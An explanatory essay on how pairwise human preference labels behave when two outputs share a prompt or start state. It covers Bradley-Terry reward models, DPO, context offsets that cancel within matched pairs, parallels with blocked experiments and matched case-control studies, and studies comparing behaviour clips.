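# Matching context in pairwise comparisons: what human preference labels measure when both outputs share a prompt or a state

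## Preference labels, shared contexts and the idea of a matched pair

A preference label records which of two outputs a person preferred, or that the person judged them equal. An output can be a written answer from a language model or a stretch of behaviour from a robot or a game-playing program. AI developers collect such labels because many of the qualities they want, such as clarity or tact, are hard to write as a formula, while people can usually point to the better of two examples. How much a label reveals depends a good deal on whether the two outputs were produced in the same context, which can be a prompt, a conversation so far, or the state or location from which an agent starts.

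Suppose a rater compares two answers to the question "What is the capital of Australia?" One is "Canberra". The other is "Canberra, which the federal government built as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne". The rater picks the longer one. The rater then compares the one-word answer with an answer to a different question, about whether a 58-year-old with a bad back should take a pension as a lump sum or as monthly payments. The pension answer has four careful paragraphs but gets one tax rule wrong, and the rater picks "Canberra".

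In the first case, the question cannot explain the choice, because both answers had the same one. Some difference between the answers led to the choice, perhaps the extra fact, the extra length, or their positions on the screen. The second label has more possible explanations. The rater may have thought the short answer did its job better than the long one did. But an easy question is also easier to answer flawlessly, and the rater may simply find geography more pleasant than tax. It is also unclear whether the rater understood the task as choosing the better text or the text that better answered its own question. Comparisons like the second, where the prompts differ, are cross-prompt comparisons. Two compared outputs that share a context form a matched pair.

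### From labels to a reward model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes several ways of collecting labels. In an early Anthropic interface, the rater held a conversation with a model and then chose between two candidate replies. OpenAI has shown ChatGPT users two responses side by side. Arena, a public site for comparing models, lets visitors call a tie. Some developers ask for a graded judgement, either on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or on an eight-point scale with no tie. Before training, they reduce each judgement to one "chosen" and one "rejected" output, which discards most of the grading. "Chosen" means only that the rater preferred that output to the other, and both may be wrong.

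One reason to have raters compare two outputs, rather than score each from one to five, is that many requests have no correct answer to score against. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert gives the example of two models asked for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Asking which poem is better makes sense even to a rater who has no idea what a poem that deserves four out of five would look like.

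To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the chance that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, where the score $r_i$ can be any number, turns this into

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

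The function $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two items with equal scores each win half the time. An item that leads by one point wins about 73% of the time, and one that leads by two points wins about 88%. Only the gap enters the formula, so scores of 1 and 0 give the same result as scores of 101 and 100.

A reward model is a model trained on preference labels to produce such scores. Typically it is a language model with an extra layer that turns its reading of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into one number, $r_\theta(x, y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. For each label, with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, training tries to shrink the loss

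$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big).$$

The loss is about 0.31 when the model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, and about 1.31 when it scores it one point below. The larger loss produces a larger correction to the weights. Both terms use the same prompt $x$, which is standard practice. Lambert describes ordinary reward models as trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

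The trained reward model scores new responses in place of the human rater. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Best-of-N sampling generates N responses to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the language model. Rejection sampling generates multiple responses, often 10 to 30, for each of many prompts, then trains the language model further on the highest-scoring ones.

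A developer can choose those winners by keeping the best response to each prompt, or by pooling all the responses and keeping the highest scores overall. In Lambert's example, which has five prompts with four responses each, keeping the top five overall selects two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best response scored only 0.6. The pooled method therefore relies on comparisons between responses to different prompts, and raters never made such comparisons if every training label came from a matched pair.

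### Paired trials, blocks and coin tosses

Statisticians worked out the logic of comparing like with like in experiments on plants and food, long before it was applied to chatbots. Fisher's *The Design of Experiments* (1935) reanalyses Charles Darwin's experiment on whether cross-fertilised maize outgrows self-fertilised maize. Darwin grew the plants in fifteen pairs. The two plants in each pair had germinated at the same time and grew in the same pot, so they had much the same soil, water and light. Fisher subtracted the height of each self-fertilised plant from that of its partner and analysed only the fifteen differences, which removed any effect of the pot that was equal for both plants. The crossed plant was taller in thirteen pairs, and the average advantage over all fifteen was about 2.6 inches, a result that only just passed the conventional 5% threshold of significance.

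Fisher concluded from this that, in general, conditions need to be alike only for the things an experimenter means to compare. One pair can grow in rich soil and another in poor soil without harming the experiment. A dataset of preference labels can therefore cover thousands of prompts of very different difficulty, provided each comparison stays within one prompt.

Fisher found one flaw in Darwin's procedure, which was that Darwin had not randomised. Two spots in the same pot are never quite identical, so Fisher wanted a separate coin toss for every pair to decide which plant got which spot. Suppose a single toss had sent all the crossed plants to the west side of their pots. If the afternoon light favoured that side, every crossed plant would have benefited, and no one could have detected this from the fifteen differences. The effect of the light would be, in Fisher's word, "confounded"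 with the effect of crossing.

A confounder is something that varies along with the quality under study and also affects the result, so that the two effects are mixed. For example, a commuter takes the bridge for two weeks in August, when schools are closed, and the tunnel for two weeks in September, when they are open. If the bridge trips are faster, the commuter can't tell how much of the difference is due to the route and how much to the school calendar, which affects traffic on both routes.

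The commuter could have held the date fixed by having a friend take the tunnel while the commuter took the bridge, both leaving at the same minute. This removes the effect of the school calendar and everything else the two drives have in common, including causes neither driver has thought of, though it introduces a difference between drivers. The commuter could also choose the route by tossing a coin each morning. Randomising leaves the variation between busy and quiet days as noise, but stops it from systematically favouring one route. Or the commuter could keep the August and September figures, estimate from other data how many minutes the school run adds, and subtract that from the September drives. Adjustment is often the only option once the data have been collected, but it corrects only for causes somebody recorded, and its accuracy depends on the estimate of their effect.

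Experimenters call the first of these methods blocking when they apply it to groups of trials. A block is a set of trials that share some nuisance factor, meaning something that affects the outcome but is not what the experiment is about. NIST's *Randomized block designs*, a page in the engineering handbook of the US standards institute, takes the case of a chip factory that wants to test four dosages of an implant material on twelve silicon wafers. Every run of the furnace is a little different. With one wafer per run, the differences between runs get added to the error of every measurement. With one wafer of each dosage in each of three runs, the engineers can compare dosages inside a run. The handbook's model for such data is

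$$Y_{ij} = \mu + T_i + B_j + \text{error},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $T_i$ is the effect of dosage $i$ and $B_j$ is the effect of furnace run $j$. For preference labels, the output takes the place of the dosage and the prompt takes the place of the furnace run.

The handbook's advice is "Block what you can, randomize what you cannot." In *To block or not to block, that is the question*, Pashley notes that people usually credit the line to the statistician George Box, and asks whether it always holds or blocking can sometimes do harm. The same question applies to matching outputs by prompt.

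### Blocks of two

The link between this tradition and reward models is quite direct. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry called their 1952 paper *Rank Analysis of Incomplete Block Designs*. An incomplete block is one too small to hold every item under test, and a paired comparison is an incomplete block of size two. (The formula itself is older. As Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, points out, Ernst Zermelo seems to have proposed it first, in 1929, for chess players.)

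Bradley came to the subject through taste testing, where small blocks are useful because a judge can taste only a few samples before tiring. In *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, Bradley (1953) also observed that some judges spread their marks over the whole scale while others use only a small part of it, and that their average marks differ. These problems matter little within a small block, because a judge has to keep a steady standard only while comparing the samples at hand.

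When the same judge compares both items in a pair, the label still depends on that judge's taste. The 1952 paper included a small trial with roast pork from pigs on three diets. Two judges each compared every pair of diets five times, making fifteen choices per judge. The first judge preferred the three diets 1, 7 and 7 times, and the second 7, 5 and 3 times. The combined totals are 8, 12 and 10, and Bradley finds no sign in them that the diets differ. However, the test for disagreement between the judges gives a result that chance would produce less than one time in fifty. Because each comparison was made by a single judge, differences in how generously the judges rate could not affect the choices, but pooling those choices still hid the judges' different preferences.

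Bradley also states that the method can place all items on one scale only if the comparisons connect them. This means that for any split of the items into two groups, someone must have compared an item in one group with an item in the other. Matched pairs in reward modelling don't meet this condition, because raters only compare answers to the same prompt. No rater has compared an answer about Canberra with an answer about pensions, for example. A reward model still scores both, because it uses the same weights for every prompt, but there are no labels for directly checking how the two scores compare.

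### What a pair can share

Context is the most important thing two outputs can have in common, though not the only one.

| What the pair may share | Usual practice |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The same for both, in ordinary reward-model training |
| Conversation history | The same up to the reply under judgement |
| Start state | Depends on the experiment; often different for clips of behaviour |
| Location | Goes with the start state; the same only if someone resets the agent to one place |
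| Rater | The same, since one person makes each choice |
| Screen layout | One screen, but two different positions on it |

With language models, it is easy to give both outputs the same context. A developer can send one prompt to a model twice, and a long conversation is no harder to copy than a short one. In many projects where raters judge every turn, the conversation continues from the answer they chose, so the next pair shares a history that partly depends on the previous label.

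Matching is harder for agents that move about in a world, because someone has to put the agent back exactly where it was before recording the second clip. This is easy in some simulators but can be very hard with a physical robot. In the clip experiments that Paul Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, the two clips generally began from different states. A rater might then see a game character next to a pile of gold in one clip and in an empty corridor in the other, and prefer the first before the character has done anything.

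When the same rater judges both outputs in a pair, differences in strictness between raters don't affect the comparison, subject to the limits that the pork trial shows. Different pairs usually have different raters, so a dataset that pools their labels mixes their tastes.

Position is the one item in the table that nobody can hold fixed when both outputs are on the screen together, because one of them has to be on the left, on top or first. In 1952 Henry Scheffé published a method for analysing paired comparisons that adjusts for such order effects after the data are collected. Fisher's remedy is simpler and uses a coin toss to decide the order of each pair.

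## What cancels when two outputs share a context

When two answers respond to the same question, a rater can't prefer one because its question was easier. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so any part of the score that depends only on the question cancels. Matched pairs therefore can't measure that part, no matter how many are collected.

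### The context offset

Start by splitting the score of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ into two parts:

$$r(x, y) = c(x) + q(x, y).$$

The context offset $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every response to that prompt. It is high when almost any system can answer the question well, or when raters enjoy the subject. The rest, $q(x, y)$, is the quality of the response relative to others in the same context. The zero of $q$ is a convention, and could be the average response or a reference system's response.

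In a matched pair both responses answer the same prompt, so the offset appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big([c(x) + q(x, y_1)] - [c(x) + q(x, y_2)]\big) = \sigma\big(q(x, y_1) - q(x, y_2)\big).$$

If $y_1$ answers prompt $x_1$ and $y_2$ answers a different prompt $x_2$, the offsets stay in:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big([c(x_1) - c(x_2)] + [q(x_1, y_1) - q(x_2, y_2)]\big).$$

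The difference between the two offsets does not reflect how well either system performed, but it shifts the probability as much as an equal difference in quality would.

Suppose an easy prompt adds 2 to any score and a hard prompt adds 0. System B's answers have quality 1 and system A's have quality 0, so B is better on both prompts.

| Comparison | Score of A | Score of B | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
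| Both on the easy prompt | 2 | 3 | 27% |
| Both on the hard prompt | 0 | 1 | 27% |
| A on the easy prompt, B on the hard one | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| A on the hard prompt, B on the easy one | 0 | 3 | 5% |

When both systems get the same prompt, A wins 27% of the time, whether the prompt is the easy one or the hard one. When A gets the easy prompt and B gets the hard one, A wins 73% of the time, and an observer who saw only those labels would conclude that A, the worse system, was better.

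An experimenter who had to use different prompts could toss a coin for each comparison to decide which system gets the easy one. A would then win 73% of the half where it gets the easy prompt and 5% of the other half, or 39% overall. B, the better system, would still come out ahead, but fitting the Bradley-Terry model to this 39% without allowing for the prompts would give a gap of 0.45 between the systems, less than half its true size.

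The example assumes that the ease of the question fully influences raters. If they try to judge each response as an answer to its own question, they may correct for some of the difference in difficulty, which would make the offsets that matter smaller. How well people can do this is an empirical question that doesn't arise for a matched pair.

### The same cancellation in medical statistics

Epidemiologists have long relied on this calculation in case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease (the cases) with people who don't (the controls) to see which group had more exposure to a suspected cause. Often they match each case with a control of the same age. Breslow and Day (1980), in *Conditional Logistic Regression for Matched Sets*, set out the standard way to analyse such pairs. Let the log-odds of disease for a person in pair $i$ with exposure $z$ be

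$$\alpha_i + \beta z,$$

where $\alpha_i$ covers age and everything else that is the same for both people in the pair. Exactly one of the two has the disease. The odds that it is person 1 rather than person 2 are the ratio of their individual odds,

$$\frac{e^{\alpha_i + \beta z_1}}{e^{\alpha_i + \beta z_2}} = e^{\beta(z_1 - z_2)},$$

which makes the probability $\sigma(\beta(z_1 - z_2))$. The constant $\alpha_i$ has gone. If "has the disease" becomes "is the output the rater chose", this is the Bradley-Terry formula for a matched pair, with $\alpha_i$ as the context offset and $\beta z$ as the quality.

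The fitting procedure is also the same. Breslow and Day point out that ordinary logistic regression software can fit the matched-pair model if the analyst enters the differences in exposure, leaves out the constant term and codes every pair as a positive outcome. A reward model's training loss has the same structure, with a neural network in place of $\beta z$ and the chosen response always first. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) recounts that Springall proposed in 1973 to model each item's strength as a weighted sum of its features, which already made the Bradley-Terry model a logistic regression on feature differences.

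Suppose $z$ is the matching variable. Then $z_1 - z_2$ is zero in every pair, so every value of $\beta$ fits the data equally well. A study that pairs women by age cannot measure how the risk of cancer rises with age, because it compares each woman who has cancer with another woman of the same age.

A study that matches pairs on age can still measure whether age changes the effect of something else, which statisticians call an interaction. Breslow and Day reanalyse 63 matched pairs from a Los Angeles study of endometrial cancer, with the women in each pair within a year or two of the same age. In 18 pairs, only one woman had a history of gall-bladder disease. The woman with that history had the cancer in 13 of these pairs, and her partner had it in the other 5, for an estimated relative risk of 13/5, or 2.6. The split was 7 to 1 under the age of 70, a relative risk of 7.0, and 6 to 4 from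 70 upwards, a relative risk of 1.5. The design allows this comparison between age groups, although with so few pairs, chance could easily account for the difference.

Similarly, matched preference labels can show that extra detail helps answers about pensions more than answers about geography. But they cannot show that questions about geography get better answers than questions about pensions, however many labels a developer collects.

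Breslow and Day show that estimating the constant for each pair, instead of cancelling it, badly biases the result, because every new pair adds another constant to estimate. With one case and one control per pair and a yes-or-no exposure, the estimated relative risk comes out as the square of the correct one, so a true relative risk of 2 tends to look like 4. A developer could make the same mistake with two responses per prompt by having raters mark each response as acceptable or not and then fitting a separate difficulty for every prompt. The estimated gap between the two systems, in log-odds, would tend to be twice its true size.

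Cancellation also requires the shared factor to be exactly equal. For this reason, the conditional model in *Unconditional or Conditional Logistic Regression Model for Age-Matched Case–Control Data?* drops variables that match exactly but keeps a term for any variable that matches only within an interval, such as age to within a few years. Likewise, if two prompts are only of "similar difficulty", some of the offset will remain.

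Matching on a variable is a mistake when researchers want to know that variable's effect. Cologne and Langholz (2007), in *Selecting Controls for Assessing Interaction in Nested Case-control Studies*, consider breast cancer among survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. If every control has the same radiation dose as her case, researchers cannot use the sample to estimate the risk from radiation while adjusting for the other factors learned in interviews. Cologne and Langholz recommend counter-matching, which picks controls whose exposure differs from the case's and corrects for this with weights. Counter-matching did better even for studying interactions. In simulations with three controls per case, it detected a departure from a purely additive model of risk 94% of the time, against 62% for matching and 38% for random selection. Proposals to compare answers across prompts have a similar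 motive.

### How much noise a shared context removes

Matching also makes comparisons more precise, and this is easiest to see with numerical scores. Suppose people grade the outputs of two systems, and the grades of each system vary from prompt to prompt with variance $\sigma^2$. (This $\sigma$ is a standard deviation and has no connection with the logistic function.) If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two systems' grades on the same prompt, the variance of the difference is

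$$\text{Var}(S_A - S_B) = \sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2\rho\sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2(1 - \rho).$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the variance of the difference between the two grades is 2 when the systems answer unrelated prompts, since $\rho$ is then zero. On shared prompts it is 1 if the correlation is 0.5, and 0.4 if the correlation is 0.8. Averaging over $n$ pairs divides the variance by $n$, so with a correlation of 0.8, 100 shared prompts give as precise a comparison as 500 pairs of unrelated prompts. If the two grades have only the offset in common, $\rho$ is the offset's share of the total variance. A negative correlation would make using shared prompts less precise than using unrelated prompts, but this would require each system to do well mainly where the other does badly.

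Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this formula to the testing of language models. Miller argues that even unrelated models tend to find the same questions easy or hard, which makes the gain in precision "free" whenever both have answered the same test. The paper's worked example takes scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with variance 1/12 each, and a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the difference then falls from 1/6 to 1/12. (Miller prints 1/9, which is a slip, as the paper's own formula gives 1/12.)

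*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives thresholds for significance at the 5% level on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. Two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by about 11 percentage points if the analyst ignores the pairing, and by about 8 points if the analyst uses it. If the analyst also averages over many attempts at each problem, the threshold falls to between 2 and 4 points. Averaging helps this much because pairing cancels only what the two models share. A model that gets a problem right on one attempt may get it wrong on the next, and Wang found that this randomness is usually larger than the variation between questions that remains after pairing. One matched pair is therefore still a noisy comparison of two systems, since either might have answered the same prompt differently.

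The same arithmetic applies when people do the grading. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) proves that with $L$ human grades per system, the paired design lowers the variance by $2/L$ times the covariance of the two systems' grades. It also reports that automatic metrics, which developers use to supplement a small number of human grades, usually correlate less well with the difference between two human grades than with either grade alone. One plausible explanation is that metrics agree with people partly because both give higher scores on easy prompts, an effect that subtraction removes.

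An evaluator who collects a grade for each output can subtract the grades to compare two outputs and still compute each prompt's average grade. A preference label records only the result of the rater's own subtraction, so nobody can recover the prompt's average from it.

### Reward models that fit the labels equally well

Adding an arbitrary function of the prompt to any reward model $r$ gives a new model, $r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)$. The two models predict the same probabilities on every matched pair, and so have the same training loss, because $f(x)$ cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. For example, suppose a reward model scores two answers about the capital of Australia at 1 and 2, and two answers about pensions at 0 and 3. Subtracting 4 from both pension scores gives −4 and −1. The model still predicts that the better pension answer beats the worse one with a probability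 of 95%, but the better answer has fallen from the highest score of the four to a score below both answers about Australia.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt. They state two results about such functions. One is that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences between responses to a prompt. The other is that they lead to the same optimal language model under the usual training objective, which rewards high scores but penalises drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best model under that objective gives a response the probability

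$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ now stands for the strength of the penalty. Adding $f(x)$ to the reward multiplies the numerator by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ and every term of $Z(x)$ by the same factor, so nothing changes. The offset is harmless here because a language model never chooses which prompt to answer. It only has to divide its probability among the possible responses to the prompt it receives. Best-of-N sampling is safe for the same reason, as is any other method that picks a winner within each prompt.

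Rafailov and colleagues also put the cancellation to practical use. Their method, direct preference optimization or DPO, trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula above gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The sum $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response, so it is impractical to compute. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when both responses share one, and the remaining terms are easy to compute. If the two responses answered different prompts, $\beta \log Z(x_1) - \beta \log Z(x_2)$ would remain, and DPO in this form would not work.

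No matched label compares an answer about Australia with one about pensions, so their ranking depends on how the reward model generalises. A very simple reward model might have two features: whether the question is about geography, and how many errors the answer contains. The geography feature is equal for both answers in every matched pair, so training never moves its weight from the developer's starting value. The model learns the weight on errors from the labels and applies it to every prompt, so it ranks a pension answer with one error below a flawless "Canberra". That ranking may be sensible, but it assumes that an error matters equally on both prompts, which no label has tested. In a large neural network the features aren't separate in this way, so it is harder to tell how much of a score the labels support.

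### Comparing scores across prompts

Reward model scores can cause problems when a developer pools responses to many prompts and picks the highest-scoring ones, or when a product shows an answer only if its score passes a threshold. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) argues that ordinary reward models' scores reflect relative preference, which makes it difficult to set a threshold that reliably separates good responses from bad ones. The paper proposes adding labels that place responses in absolute categories (good, normal or bad).

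*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much the offsets matter for this kind of selection. It used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4, with four responses to each prompt. Six reward models scored all the responses, and the study kept the top 30% for each model. These selections had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, while random selection would have given 2.83. The study then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt. This changes no ranking within a prompt, so a benchmark that only compares responses to the same prompt would give each model the same result. But it replaced between 23% and 50% of the selected responses and lowered the selection's average rating by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

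The fall in quality means that the offsets the researchers removed were useful. This is somewhat surprising because three of the six models were trained on pairwise preferences, and one of those three lost the most quality. Matched labels leave the offset undetermined in principle, but these models had generalised well enough to favour prompts with better answers.

The same paper also reports less reassuring results on a successor dataset, HelpSteer2. The average human rating there hardly differs from one prompt to another, yet between 34% and 64% of the variation in the models' scores lies between prompts. A threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but for five of the six models it kept 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2. Some of that increase may be legitimate, because the two datasets have different responses and raters, and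 Modrzejewski and Radzikowski could not separate these causes. Even so, a developer who reused the threshold with one of those five models would keep many more responses than intended.

A model can learn the offset if its training data contain information about it. Training on ratings penalizes a model whenever its average score for a prompt differs from the average human rating, and this penalty determines the offset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models with and without this penalty. At the larger of two model sizes, the model without it was slightly better at ranking responses within a prompt (76.1% accuracy against 75.3%), but its selection across prompts was worse by 0.118 rating points. It is less clear whether such differences matter for the language model a developer eventually trains, because a preliminary fine-tuning experiment found no difference between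 data selected with and without the offsets.

### When context changes which output is better

An offset cancels only if it is equal for both outputs. Context can also affect the gap between them, and matching does not remove that effect.

In the mildest case, the gap between the two systems changes size from one prompt to the next. Two competent systems asked for the capital of Australia will both answer "Canberra", so a rater has little reason to prefer either, while a question about pensions gives the better system more opportunity to produce a better answer. If the gap in score is 0.1 on the first prompt and 1 on the second, the better system wins 52% of the time on the first and 73% on the second.

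Differences in raters' confidence can have a similar effect. In the Bradley-Terry model, as Sun and colleagues explain, each rater adds a personal error to the score of each response and picks the response with the higher total. The model assumes that the difference between the two errors follows the same logistic distribution for every prompt. A rater's fondness for a topic adds the same amount to both responses, so it cancels. But if raters are less sure about tax than about geography, the assumption fails, and the same gap in quality splits their choices closer to 50/50 on the tax question.

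Context can also change which system ranks higher. Suppose system A writes short answers and system B writes thorough ones. On simple factual questions, A leads by 1 point and wins 73% of matched comparisons. On planning questions, B leads by 2 points and A wins only 12%. Each label correctly measures quality in its own context, but neither system is better in general. A's overall win rate is 43% if the two kinds of question are equally common in the test, and 61% if factual questions make up 80% of it. A ranks higher overall when factual questions make up more than about 62% of the test.

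Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, require that if an evaluation mixes two sets of prompts in certain proportions, its overall result should be the two separate results mixed in the same proportions. They also require that, for a single prompt and pair of responses, the result should rise with the probability that raters prefer the model's response. They prove that only a win rate, possibly after rescaling the individual preference probabilities, satisfies these and a few similar conditions. Every such win rate is an average over a distribution of prompts, so it depends on the distribution the evaluator chooses.

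Because matched pairs allow estimates of interactions, an evaluator can report a separate figure for each type of question instead of combining them with weights that readers can't see. In the example, the evaluator would report 73% for factual questions and 12% for planning, and readers could weight the two figures by the questions they expect to ask.

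## Comparing clips of behaviour that start from the same or different states

*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) describes an early method for learning from comparisons of behaviour. A program picks a state and runs two candidate policies (rules for choosing actions) from that same state. An expert then judges which of the two short runs is closer to the desired behaviour. Most runs lasted 10 steps, but those in a simulated bicycle task lasted 300, which is only a few seconds of riding.

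This method needs a simulator that can start from any state. Someone also has to decide which states are worth starting from, and Wilson and colleagues suggest leaving out those in which the bicycle has already crashed. The expert in their experiments was a program that compared each run with what a good policy would have done from the same state. The results therefore show that a learner can use such answers, but not how well people would give them.

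Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) did not use resets in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their clips came from the agent's training, lasted one to two seconds and generally began in different states. One reason for not using resets was that in a complicated game or robot simulation, an agent could never reach most randomly chosen states. They acknowledged that different starting states make a rater's choice harder to interpret.

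Christiano and colleagues dealt with this partly through instructions. Contractors who judged Atari games first played the game for five minutes. The researchers then asked them to choose the clip in which better things happened and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. For example, it did not matter if one agent had more lives or had reached a more advanced level. If the agent was already dead when a clip began, contractors could treat the clip as average play.

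Starting both clips from the same state removes the effect of extra lives, whatever the rater thinks of them. An instruction to ignore extra lives works only if the rater can follow it, which may be difficult in a clip of one or two seconds. Christiano and colleagues found that raters of short clips needed a while just to understand the situation, so they had to study the start closely before they could disregard it.

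In the racing game Enduro, raters seem to have judged more than what happened in the clip. The instructions were to favour passing as many cars as possible, but raters tended to reward any progress towards passing one. This helped, because the agent played better than one trained with the same learning algorithm on the game's real score. However, a rater who gives credit for a car that the agent is about to pass may also give credit to a clip that merely starts close behind one.

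With 700 human labels per task, the method nearly matched training on the true reward across a set of simulated robotics tasks. In most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of computer-generated labels, or slightly worse. The computer always chose the clip with the higher total reward, so different start states could not mislead it as they might mislead a person. Christiano and colleagues suggest several reasons why human labels sometimes did worse, including contractors' mistakes and disagreements, but the experiment cannot show whether the start states contributed.

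### Three ways to score a clip

The effect of a shared start depends on how raters judge a clip. Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point of reward for every move and gains 50 when it arrives. The value of a state is the expected total reward from there if the van makes the best possible choices, so a state ten moves from the destination has a value of 40.

Segment P starts ten moves from the destination, in a state worth 40, and drives three moves straight towards it. It earns −3 and ends in a state worth 43. Segment Q starts four moves from the destination, in a state worth 46. It moves away, back, and away again, so it also earns −3 and ends in a state worth 45.

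The partial return, which is the sum of the rewards earned within the segment, is −3 for both, so a rater who judged only by partial return would choose each segment half the time. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters judge this way, and most later work on clips has made the same assumption.

A rater who also cares where the van ends up might add the value of the end state. This gives P a score of −3 + 43 = 40 and Q a score of −3 + 45 = 42. Q now scores higher because its van started much closer, even though it was driven badly.

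Regret measures how far a segment's decisions fell short of the best possible from where it started. When every action has a predictable result, it is

$$\text{regret} = V(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[\text{partial return} + V(s_{\text{end}})\big],$$

where $V(s)$ is the value of state $s$. P has a regret of 40 − 40 = 0, since every move was the best available. Q has a regret of 46 − 42 = 4, because each of its two wrong moves cost 2. A rater who judged by regret would prefer P.

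If scores enter the Bradley-Terry model unscaled, a rater who adds the end value picks Q 88% of the time, and a rater who goes by regret picks P 98% of the time. If P instead starts four moves from the destination, as Q does, three good moves take it to a state worth 49.

| | P, starting at 40 | Q, starting at 46 | P, starting at 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Value of end state | 43 | 45 | 49 |
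| Partial return plus end value | 40 | 42 | 46 |
| Regret (lower is better) | 0 | 4 | 0 |

When both segments start from the same state, P is ahead by 4 whether we score them by partial return plus end value or by regret. The two rules agree because partial return plus end value always equals the start state's value minus the regret. The start value is therefore a context offset, which cancels when both segments share it.

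Partial return still gives a tie, because it ignores what happens after the clips end, even when they start in the same state. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a special case in which regret reduces to partial return. Both clips must start in the same state and run until the task is over, and every action must have a predictable result. The end states then have no value and the start values cancel, which leaves only the rewards along the way.

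An ordinary comparison of two chatbot answers is close to this case if we treat the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action that ends the task. A comparison of clips that stop halfway through a drive or a game is not, because the task is still unfinished when the clips end.

### How people judged a delivery van

Knox and colleagues tested these rules on people, using a richer version of the van task. The van moved on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination gave a reward of 50 and hitting a sheep gave a reward of -50, and either one ended the task. Each move subtracted 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick road. Some cells held a coin that added 1 or a roadblock that subtracted 1. The coins did not disappear when the van collected them, so the van's location was the complete state of the task.

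The subjects, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, learned the task by driving the van themselves. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments, and could also answer "same" or "can't tell". Knox and colleagues excluded 58 of the 143 subjects for poor scores on a comprehension test and another 35 for preferring a crash into a sheep over no crash. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 preferences.

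The researchers first grouped pairs that had the same difference in partial return. Partial return predicts the same split of choices for every pair in a group. But subjects tended to prefer the segment in which the value of the van's state had risen more or fallen less, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. Only two groups had enough suitable pairs for this test, but the result still makes it unlikely that people were judging by partial return alone.

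Knox and colleagues then compared how well each rule predicted the choices, using the same kind of loss that developers use to train reward models.

| Rule | Average loss on held-out choices |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret predicted the choices best, but still far from completely. Its loss of 0.57 means it typically gave the subject's actual choice a probability of about 56%, compared with 54% for partial return. Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because no rule can do better than a coin toss when the subject answers "same".

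These figures also depend on how the researchers chose the pairs. They began with nearly 30 million possible pairs and deliberately chose many on which partial return and regret disagreed. The gap between the two rules might be smaller in a random sample of clips. The researchers later added a second batch of pairs to help the partial-return model, which had learned very poor reward functions from the first batch.

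The first batch included pairs of segments with the same start and pairs with different starts. Comparing the two groups would have directly tested how a shared start affects people's choices, but the published losses pool all the pairs.

In an appendix, Knox and colleagues fitted a more flexible rule that gave separate weights to the start value, the partial return and the end value. Regret implies weights in the ratio −1 to 1 to 1. The fitted ratio was −0.53 to 1 to 0.94, and the loss fell to 0.55. Subjects seem to have given the end value almost the full weight that regret implies, but the start value only about half.

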